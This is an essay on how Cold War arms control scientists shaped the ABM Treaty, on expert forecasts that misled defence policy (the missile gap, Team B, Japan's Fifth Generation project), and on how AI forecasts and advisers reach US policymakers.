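The strategist Colin Gray dated the invention of modern arms control theory to 1958–60. In 1958 Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to discuss surprise attack. According to Johan Holst, a Norwegian strategist who studied the meeting, the Westerners often expected to convince the Soviets by logical argument. They failed, but the preparations had brought scientists and strategists together, and in 1960 the American Academy of Arts and Sciences gathered many of them for a summer study. The academy's journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn issue to arms control. An enlarged book edition, edited by the mathematician Donald Brennan, sold all 20,000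 copies printed, an unheard-of number for such a specialised work.

A joint faculty seminar at Harvard and MIT continued the discussion. The book that best sums up the school's thinking is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had spent a year at RAND, and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist. It defined arms control broadly, as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and cheaper to prepare for. Disarmament was only one possible means, and adding safer weapons might sometimes work better. This view put Schelling and Halperin at odds with the peace movement, although some scientists who favoured disarmament supported arms control as a temporary measure.

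This first stage of Adler's account is the best documented, because the dated reports, membership lists and books all survive. Wilson nevertheless disputes what they show. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), he pointed out that American strategists talked about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, so they could not have derived the policy from the theory. He also found that they applied the theory inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. His objection is strong for silos and submarines, which the armed services were happy to buy, but weaker for missile defence, where following the theory meant the Army had to give up a weapon it badly wanted.

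### How politicians took it up

When John F. Kennedy became president in 1961, members of the circle moved into government. Wiesner became his science adviser. McGeorge Bundy, a Harvard dean, became national security adviser, and the RAND analysts Henry Rowen and Alain Enthoven went to the Pentagon to work under Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. Schelling stayed at Harvard and advised the administration. Later that year Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control its own budget and officials to argue for it when departments disagreed.

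The hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963, was an early result. Schelling had pressed for it, and Adler reconstructed its origins from a history by William Ury and from interviews. The hotline suited the theory, which treated accidental war mainly as a problem of information and decisions. It was also cheap and needed no inspectors.

Missile defence was a much harder issue for arms control experts. In 1964 Wiesner and York argued in *Scientific American* that more weapons were making the United States less safe and that the problem had no technical solution. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, called the article "outrageous" and "dirty pool". In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked the current and former presidential science advisers and heads of Pentagon research whether to build a defence against a Soviet missile attack, and none of them recommended it.

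McNamara agreed with them. In a speech that September he warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons and described the arms race as an "action-reaction phenomenon", which was almost exactly the experts' argument. Yet in the same speech he announced Sentinel, a missile defence system with fifteen sites across the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. He justified it as protection against China. Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited missile defence without a Soviet agreement. The speech is strong evidence that the experts' theory had reached the secretary of defense, and that his agreement was not enough to prevent the decision to build Sentinel.

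Schelling described the change when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 1969. He said that concern for the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become the main test for choosing a weapon and for designing an agreement with Moscow. He was not a neutral witness, since he was describing his own side's success, but McNamara's speech and the official negotiating positions of the following years support his account.

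### How much the Soviet Union learned

Adler's boldest claim is that the Americans taught the theory to the Soviets. They had several opportunities to do so. Scientists from both blocs had met at the Pugwash conferences since 1957. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave a paper on how missile defence could drive an arms race. From 1965 a smaller Soviet-American group, organised around the Harvard chemist Paul Doty, met for ten years.

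Soviet officials were slow to agree. In November 1964 they paraded what looked like an anti-missile system, which Western analysts called Galosh. When McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why he objected to missile defence at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was not.

Adler relied on Soviet publications, memoirs and what Soviet experts told him to show that minds changed. In 1964 and 1965 Soviet writers published many articles on a possible change of military doctrine. In November 1971 V. V. Larionov published an article on "strategic sufficiency" in the journal of Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, and Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, later repeated one of its points. These sources show that Soviet experts knew the American arguments and that some officials came to use them, but not that the arguments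 caused the change. Adler himself listed other motives for signing a treaty: Soviet leaders thought that the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal equality with the United States, hoped for better relations with the West and could use the savings in the civilian economy.

Soviet missile deployments in the 1970s also count against a full conversion. A government that had accepted the theory would have avoided large, accurate land-based missiles, which threaten the other side's silos, but the Soviet Union deployed many of them. A simpler explanation is that Moscow wanted to stop an American defence that it feared it could not match, and used the theory as a respectable argument against it.

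### The bargain inside the Nixon administration

The American side also had more than one motive for the agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes officials who wanted stability from those who wanted advantage, meaning an agreement that would restrict the Soviet Union more than the United States. Both groups held senior posts under Nixon, who took office in January 1969. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted a ban on missile defence. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than anything the Soviets could build.

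In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of a dozen sites meant mainly to protect missile silos. Scientists testified on both sides at congressional hearings, though not in equal numbers. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who usually spoke in public on defence opposed it. Residents near planned sites had also objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. That August the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour.

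The experts had lost the vote, but its closeness changed the Pentagon's position. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites in the near future. If the United States could not build more, they wanted a treaty that would stop the Soviets from building more, so they came to support the low limit that Smith and Rogers already favoured. The United States proposed very low limits in April 1970, and the Soviets immediately accepted the principle.

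Laird and Packard soon regretted it. When the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites, they pushed for four American bases to one Soviet base, and the negotiators spent most of a year on that demand and then on a ratio of two to one. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, finally decided that Moscow would accept only equality. Kissinger had told Nixon in May 1969 to seek an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The treaty gave each camp some of what it wanted. It limited deployment for the stability camp, and for the advantage camp it allowed testing at agreed ranges and research on more exotic defences. The advantage camp also insisted, over Soviet objections, on a clause allowing either side to withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

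Officials who rejected the experts' theory still accepted the policy based on it, because Congress had made the alternative unavailable. The experts had helped build the opposition in Congress, and they had a workable proposal ready when the Pentagon changed its mind.

### Persistence

In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one base each. The United States finished its base in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it within months. The theory still had followers after the base closed, and in the 1980s supporters of disarmament also took up the treaty, reasoning that neither side would cut its missiles if the other might build missile defences. The Reagan administration tested the treaty's limits with its Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme of research into space-based and other defences, but did not withdraw from the treaty.

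The ABM Treaty remained in force for thirty years, until ten years after the end of the rivalry it was meant to steady. Institutions explain much of this. The agency, the negotiating teams and a generation of trained officials made arms control theory the normal way to judge a weapon. But the people who wanted advantage had also written a withdrawal clause into the treaty. President George W. Bush used it to give notice in December 2001, and the treaty lapsed six months later.

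### Satellites, cost and rival experts

Satellites, like domestic politics, are an explanation that competes with Adler's. A treaty needs a way to detect cheating, and American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Scharre and Lamberth distinguish whether an agreement is desirable, which depends on how governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horrors and dangers, from whether it is feasible, which depends partly on whether they can verify it. Satellites made the ABM Treaty feasible, since radars and launch sites are large and take years to build. They do not explain why anyone wanted the treaty, because they were already flying in 1967, when Kosygin defended missile defence, and could photograph offensive missile silos just as well.

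Cost mattered more, because Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes and did not want to join an expensive race in missile defence. But a president cannot judge from price alone whether a weapon is worth buying. The belief that missile defence was a waste of money rested partly on the experts' judgement that an enemy could overcome it more cheaply by building extra missiles, so the cost explanation and the expert explanation overlap.

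Disagreement among experts is the hardest fact for Adler's account to explain, because it shows that expertise alone did not settle the question. Wohlstetter, whose RAND studies had started the worry about vulnerable forces, supported Safeguard. His position was consistent, because defending missile silos, unlike defending cities, helps weapons survive a first strike. Brennan, the editor of the 1961 collection, also came to favour missile defence. Adler allowed for factions inside the community and for a rival school that thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. But when two founders of a theory reach the opposite policy conclusion from their colleagues, an official can choose the expert who agrees with him.

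Wilson's explanation is less flattering. He argues that the advisers were tied to the weapons laboratories and contractors, and that their arguments always ended in more research and development. Matias (2026), in a blog essay also called *Strange Stability*, retells the book's account of Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin, who became famous for criticising missile defence in *Scientific American* in 1968. In this account, their first draft supported the system, the magazine's editors helped to reverse its position, and both men had contracts with weapons makers. If so, readers were wrong to think of them as independent.

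The treaty allowed research to continue, which fits Wilson's argument. But Maurer's record of the negotiations shows that Laird and Packard fought to keep testing, while the stability camp repeatedly proposed a complete ban that would have ended tests as well. On this issue at least, the most committed arms controllers wanted tighter limits on weapons work than the government would accept.

### The lessons Matthijs Maas drew for military AI

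Maas (2019) drew three lessons from the history of nuclear weapons about whether states could control military AI. Norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. Organised epistemic communities can spur arms control. And many military uses of AI will remain vulnerable to "normal accidents", failures that arise from the ordinary workings of a complex system, so promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

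Maas's second lesson draws on Adler's article. In a May 2023 comment on *Linkpost*, a post that recommended the article to the effective altruism movement, Maas wrote that he had drawn on it. The post described the arms control scientists as similar in many ways to that movement, to which many AI safety researchers belong. So some people in the AI safety community already know this history and regard it as a model.

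"Catalyse" describes the arms control experts' role well, because they sped up and shaped the agreement, though most of the motive for it came from other people. Their success doesn't show that a similar community could produce an agreement between governments that saw no other advantage in one.

The nuclear case also does not transfer easily to AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found the same differences mentioned repeatedly: AI is software and hard to inspect, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still help show what will not work. Satellite monitoring is one example, because satellites cannot photograph a model's abilities. Several of the studies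 propose monitoring advanced chips instead, because these are physical objects from a few suppliers.

Experts have begun to build something like the old network. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that more than 100 experts met at Asilomar in California in April 2026 to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. The organisers later issued seven principles. One requires meaningful human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, the kind of assurance that Maas had judged largely inadequate. Pugwash and the Doty group met year after year, but AI developers, governments and security experts still have no standing forum that brings them together, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026).

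### What the arms controllers had that AGI forecasters lack

Arms control experts advised on weapons that existed. A senator in 1969 could look at a map of missile sites, and everyone knew what a nuclear bomb did to a city. AGI forecasters are asking officials to prepare for a system that nobody has built. This difference has narrowed, because current models already do things that worry security officials. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. But this supports acting on cyberattacks now more directly than it supports any date for AGI.

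Arms control experts and AGI forecasters are more alike in how little they could test their forecasts. Matias cites a review of Wilson's book by Michael Axel, a naval commander, who argued that officials rely on experts' speculative forecasts because nuclear weapons are rarely used. The same reliance could help AGI forecasters, whether or not their forecasts are good.

The arms controllers also had proposals that a government could adopt, such as installing a hotline, putting missiles in submarines or limiting the number of missile defence bases. Their theory gave a reason for each, and the limit on bases was simple enough that people who rejected the theory could support it. A forecast that AGI will probably arrive by 2031 does not by itself imply any policy. Some people who expect AGI soon propose limits on chips or tests for dangerous abilities, but a person could support either without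 believing the forecast.

Security clearances let Wiesner, York and their colleagues see the same secret estimates as officials, so a general could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. The most valuable secrets about AGI belong to companies, so the nearest equivalent to a clearance is access like METR's at Anthropic. A forecaster with only a government clearance could still miss the most important evidence.

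Government posts were probably the arms controllers' greatest advantage. They sat on the president's science committee, worked in the Pentagon and ran an agency whose director led the American delegation to the talks with Moscow. When the Pentagon's calculations changed in late 1969, people who favored a low limit were already arguing for it inside the government. Kokotajlo was able to present his views in Senate testimony, but it did not give him a government post.

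Arms control experts took time to win government posts, and longer to shape policy from them. Eleven years passed between the first books on arms control theory and the treaty, so the experts had time to recover from losing on Sentinel in 1967 and on Safeguard in 1969. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If that date is right, its members have perhaps a year to do what took the arms control experts more than a decade.

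## Expert forecasts that moved defence policy and proved wrong

In 1957 the Gaither Committee told President Eisenhower in a secret report that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. Jerome Wiesner, who later became one of the founders of arms control, directed the committee's staff. In 1961 American satellites found almost no missiles that could do this. Expert forecasts also misled American officials in 1976, when a panel of outsiders reassessed Soviet intentions, and in the early 1980s, when Japan announced a plan to build intelligent computers.

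### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and in October it launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies had expected Soviet ICBMs to enter service in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right, but after Sputnik they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959. Garthoff calls the reaction "somewhat panicked" in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter in a CIA history.

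In spring 1957 the Gaither Committee, officially the Security Resources Panel, began studying how to protect civilians in a nuclear war. On 7 November it presented *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* to the National Security Council. The committee warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to attack the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that the United States relied on for deterrence, while it was "almost completely vulnerable". It recommended increasing the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years and the rest another $25 billion, when the whole defence budget was $38 billion a year. It also warned that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

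The numbers that made the missile gap famous came from the intelligence agencies. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. By 1960 they had lowered that figure but could not agree on a new one. The table compares their 1960 forecasts, from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), with Garthoff's later figures for the launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

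| Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | No more than 209 |

The agencies had very little direct evidence. In their August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, they acknowledged that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site away from the test range, or any troops training to use one. So they reasoned from what Soviet planners ought to want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple the American bomber bases, but conceded that the answers varied too much to be reliable. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that his colleagues overestimated the Soviet force because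 they dismissed that evidence as insufficient.

Soviet engineers nearly stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected technical trouble.

The Air Force flew the bombers and was building America's own ICBMs, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet force. It gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Their estimates were closer to the truth but also served their own interests, so their accuracy does not prove that their analysts were less biased. Self-interest also cannot explain why the State Department's intelligence office, which had no missiles to buy, came close to the Air Force's position.

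Garthoff puts more weight on the shortage of information and on a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. But this habit does not explain all their mistakes either. In the same years, they expected the Soviet Union to have about 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, and it eventually had 709. Garthoff thinks they assumed Soviet planners shared the American preoccupation with weapons that could cross an ocean.

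The Gaither report soon leaked, according to *This flawed government report triggered nuclear panic in Cold War*, an article on the popular history site We Are The Mighty. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop became the leading promoter of the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The public could not read the report until 1973, when a government committee released it after an appeal by The New York Times (1973). For more than fifteen years, most people knew about the panel's warning but not its admission about the facts.

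Satellite photographs ended the argument. In September 1961 a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force dissented and estimated about 50. The other agencies now thought that the Soviets had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first-generation missiles and wait for a better model. They added that Soviet propaganda had deliberately created an image of great strength, which contributed to the earlier error.

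Eisenhower had declined to pay for the nationwide shelters. The American missile programme continued after the missile gap estimate was corrected in 1961. From 1963 to 1967 the United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers, so fear of a gap cannot have been the only reason for building them. From 1964 to 1968 American analysts made the opposite mistake, predicting each year that the Soviet Union would not try to match American numbers. In 1969 it overtook the United States in ICBMs.

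### Team B

Those low estimates gave critics of the CIA a real grievance. Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, proposed giving other experts the same secret data and asking them for a rival assessment. CIA director William Colby refused in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976, an election year in which President Ford faced a strong challenge from the right of his party (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

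Two of the outside panels studied missile accuracy and air defence. "Team B" usually refers to the panel that studied Soviet objectives. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led it, and its members included Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report.

*Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) argued that CIA analysts paid too much attention to weapons and too little to what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. It warned that within ten years those leaders might "well expect to achieve a degree of military superiority" that would allow a much more aggressive foreign policy. The report also treated it as ominous that American intelligence had found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound. This was a mistake in probability, because if finding such a system would have raised the estimate of the danger,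 not finding one should have lowered it, at least slightly.

Garthoff later compared the panel's specific claims with what happened:

- Team B expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and the Soviet Union had 235.
- It expected a mobile missile defence system, which the Soviet Union never fielded.
- It worried that the Soviets might convert their mobile SS-20 missiles into ICBMs, and they converted none.
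- It described a relentless rise in military effort that the civilian economy would not restrain. In fact Soviet leaders had just reduced the growth of military spending, and they did not raise it again for nine years.

When the ten years were up, Mikhail Gorbachev was calling for radical disarmament. Garthoff concluded that "virtually all" of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. He was not neutral, having worked on the CIA's estimates and on the arms negotiations that Team B's supporters attacked, but the numbers do not depend on his opinions. Team B also pushed in the wrong direction, because the official estimates made in every year from 1974 to 1986 already exaggerated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range forces.

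Other reviewers were kinder about the panel's criticism of methods. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* approved of outside review and accepted some of Team B's points, especially on technical questions, but objected that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion. It did not try to judge which side's estimates were correct. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, agreed that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet motives, but called the charge that they always underestimated them "far too simplistic". Some readers still defend the panel. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of its report, with an introduction arguing that American analysts still have some of the faults it described.

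Soviet motives are harder to establish than the number of bombers. The most relevant later evidence comes from Pavel Podvig, who studied documents from the Soviet weapons programmes. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008), he concludes that the build-up came mainly from the inertia of the military industry and the lack of any way to contain it, though he adds that the Soviet Union did seek military advantage, or at least parity. If he is right, Team B was correct that a build-up was under way but wrong to think it followed a plan.

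The panel's conclusions reached the press quickly but, according to Garthoff, had little direct effect on later estimates. Their political effect was probably larger. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for a harder line on Moscow, and a number of its members later worked for the Reagan administration, according to the wiki Powerbase. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asks whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. It is hard to tell, because the panel's members already held these views and would have campaigned for them anyway, though the exercise let them say that they had seen the secret evidence.

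### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. An unsigned blog post, *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, puts the cost at more than 57 billion yen. In 1983 *The Fifth Generation*, by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could take the lead in computing from the United States and called for a national response.

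Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and had helped found two companies in that business, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp. He therefore stood to gain if the government took his advice. But the Japanese project was public, so its existence was not in doubt, though nobody knew whether the technology would work.

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan to build a broad base of "machine intelligence technology" at an estimated cost of about $600 million over the first five years. DARPA chose three military applications to drive the work: a vehicle that could steer itself, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. These needed software for vision, speech and reasoning, which needed new kinds of computer,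 which needed better chips. DARPA planned to develop all of these at once, on linked timelines.

Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace the programme to two men with different aims. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to rebuild a research field weakened by budget cuts since the mid-1970s. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, had to sell the idea, so he tied it to Reagan's defence build-up and to the worry in Congress about Japan. Kahn doubted that anyone could name the applications in advance, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, but Cooper saw that the money depended on naming them. The Japanese threat therefore helped to fund something that DARPA's researchers already wanted. According to one American paper of the period, now online at the Nautilus Institute (2012), the Japanese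 "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to advanced computers.

DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993 and did not achieve machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman found that expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition and language software met or exceeded their targets. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the Navy got two useful planning systems. Another piece of software, which planned the loading of military transport, is said to have justified all the money spent on AI through its use in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman blame the overall failure on the plan to connect technologies that did not yet exist, which meant that a vehicle needing vision software failed without it, however good its computers were.

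Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its goals, and over the same decade America's lead in AI and software engineering grew. DARPA never accounted publicly for the results of the American programme. It moved the money towards high-performance computing, and Congress did not ask what had become of the original promise. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme but then cancelled the contract because, as Roland recalls, a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies.

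### Counting weapons and predicting inventions

In each case the experts gave officials only a few years to act, and the deadline often moved. Between 1946 and 1952 American analysts repeatedly placed the moment of greatest Soviet strength one and a half to two years ahead. Later they repeatedly revised the date by which Soviet missiles could destroy American ICBMs in their silos. In 1973 they expected a high threat by 1982, in 1978 they moved the date up to 1980 or 1981, and by about 1984 they had put it off to the early 1990s. Predicted dates for AGI receded in much the same way in the old forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala examined.

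In each case, the experts or their sponsors also stood to gain missiles, a harder foreign policy or research money. This is a reason to check their evidence, but it does not show they were wrong. The Army had a motive to give low estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and its estimates were the best available.

The three forecasts differ in what could have proved them wrong.

| Case | What the experts were estimating | What corrected them | How long it took |
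|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | A rival's weapons, now and in the next few years | Satellite photographs | About four years |
| Team B | A rival's intentions over ten years | Soviet behaviour, then Soviet documents | Ten years or more |
| Fifth Generation | Whether a new technology would work | The project's own deadline | About ten years |

AGI timelines are mostly like the 1983 forecasts of when a computer would be able to drive a car, which no spy could have checked because nobody in Tokyo or Washington knew the answer. Even full access to AI companies' records would not settle the date. In 1961, by contrast, the Soviet Union knew how many missiles it had, so the Americans needed only better intelligence to find out. Claims about China's plans for AGI are more like Team B's claims, because they concern the intentions of a secretive rival.

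Errors in technology forecasts are often errors of timing. Engineers did eventually build self-driving vehicles and computers that hold a conversation, but decades after the dates in DARPA's plan. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that the time was not yet ripe for many of the programme's goals. A defence department that buys equipment based on a forecast can waste its money even if the forecast is wrong only about the date.

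Spending in response to a forecast can also change the outcome. Garthoff criticises American analysts for treating the Soviet threat as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to American weapons and plans. Part of a later Soviet build-up could therefore seem to confirm an earlier American fear.

### The argument of "Making AI Inevitable"

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AGI will soon transform society is mostly about history and philosophy, and that better knowledge of today's AI would not settle it. They say anyone who expects AGI soon has to believe that intelligence without a biological brain is possible and that we would recognise it, that long-run patterns in history are stable enough to extend into the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. None of these beliefs can be proved scientifically, and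 anyone who feels certain of AGI needs to be certain of all three.

Some predictions of accelerating progress come from extending past trends. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, assumed that human thought followed a similar law, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later gave the idea its best-known modern form, arguing that each technology levels off but a faster one replaces it, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His main critic, Theodore Modis, replied that anything under competitive pressure eventually slows down and is better described by an S-curve.

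Early data cannot easily show whether growth will continue or level off. Suppose one quantity doubles every year, while another starts at the same size and at first grows almost as fast, but can never exceed 1,000 times its starting value. After five years the first has grown 32-fold and the second 31-fold, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. After ten years they have grown about 1,024-fold and 506-fold, and after twelve, 4,096-fold and 804-fold. By the time the difference is obvious, a government may have spent several years planning around the wrong forecast.

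Fisher and Severini also criticise the sceptics. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent. They accept that the case for AGI can be made in a weaker form, as a probability. They worry more that belief in AGI can bring it about, because companies and governments that think it inevitable will race to build it first. The American response to Japan's project is a small example of such a race, although it did not produce what either country had planned.

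Fisher and Severini's argument works best against forecasts that reach decades ahead, such as Kurzweil's. A forecaster who gives even odds of a milestone before 2028 needs exponential growth to continue for only another year or two. Fisher and Severini also cite research suggesting that new ideas are becoming harder to find, and suggest that AI progress may soon slow. By METR's estimates, it has sped up since then. A slowdown could still come, since growth also speeds up in the early part of an S-curve, but a forecaster who predicted one in early 2025 would have been wrong so far.

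### What a false alarm proves

A record of wrong forecasts is evidence about how much to trust the next one. Suppose an official puts the chance of some danger arriving within five years at 10 percent, and experts then raise the alarm. If such experts do so 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 30 percent of the time when it is not, the official should raise the estimate to 25 percent. If their record shows that they raise the alarm 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. It should not fall to zero, because an unreliable warning is not evidence of safety. The official still has to base the 10 percent on other evidence.

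The three cases are also a one-sided sample, because each is famous for being a mistake. The same agencies missed real dangers. For five years they said that Moscow would not try to match the American missile force. In 1962 they agreed unanimously that Soviet leaders probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba, shortly before U-2 aircraft photographed missile sites there. Even the worst missile-gap forecasts were wrong partly about timing. In June 1961 the Air Force said that the Soviet Union could have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966, a number the Soviets reached in 1971.

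Officials can learn more from how a forecast was made than from counting old failures. The 1960 estimates relied on reasoning about what a rival ought to want, although the analysts had looked for launch sites and found none. Forecasts of AI progress in 2026 have a much better starting point because they use measurements of existing models, but getting from those measurements to AGI still requires judgement. The Army's 1960 footnote suggests asking any forecaster what they have looked for and not found, and whether that changed their estimate.

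## The people and institutions that carry AI forecasts to officials

Most AGI forecasts come from outside the government, unlike the missile estimates of 1960, which came from its own agencies. Some legislators who hear these forecasts admit they know little about the subject. Representative Josh Brecheen, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, called one hearing an "exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

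In the United States, forecasts reach officials through fellowships, think tanks, company briefings, hearings, published scenarios, the trade press and people who change jobs. Researchers can document these routes fairly easily because people announce their jobs, grants and testimony, but proving that a forecast changed a decision is much harder.

### People who change jobs

Jason Matheny has worked at many of the institutions that bring AI forecasts to Washington. He directed IARPA, the agency that funded the superforecasting tournaments, and was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019. He then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House before becoming chief executive of RAND. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), he joined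 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, in September 2023 while running RAND. He had recently urged Congress to require licences for advanced AI.

Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House, also moved to RAND. In April 2023 he circulated a licensing proposal by email and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman told Politico that the document was not yet final.

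That September Alstott testified at a Senate hearing on national security threats, covered in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). Senator Mitt Romney responded that the testimony he had heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is unusually direct evidence that a witness affected a senator, although "underscored" suggests that Romney was already frightened.

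Officials who already expect powerful AI soon do not need outsiders to persuade them. But presidents and senators tend to hire people whose views they like, so a new adviser's arrival may result from a policy rather than cause it, as with Dunlop's "governmental" epistemic communities.

### Fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows this. Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

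Politico reported that by October 2023, current and former fellows were working in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

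Congressional staff read what senators don't have time to read, and they decide whom to invite and which papers to pass on. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that the fellows would help draft legislation, but the offices described more modest roles. Young's aides said that his fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research, before joining the committee's staff permanently.

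Permanent jobs matter because, as Haas argued, experts keep their influence by gaining posts in institutions. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for potential donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Politico reported that several fellows worked close to AI bills, but it did not identify any clause a fellow wrote or any forecast a fellow passed on.

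### Think tanks and the money behind them

Open Philanthropy also funded several of the think tanks that officials consult on AI. Politico reported these grants:

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Horizon's first fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| RAND, for research on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
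| RAND, for research on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

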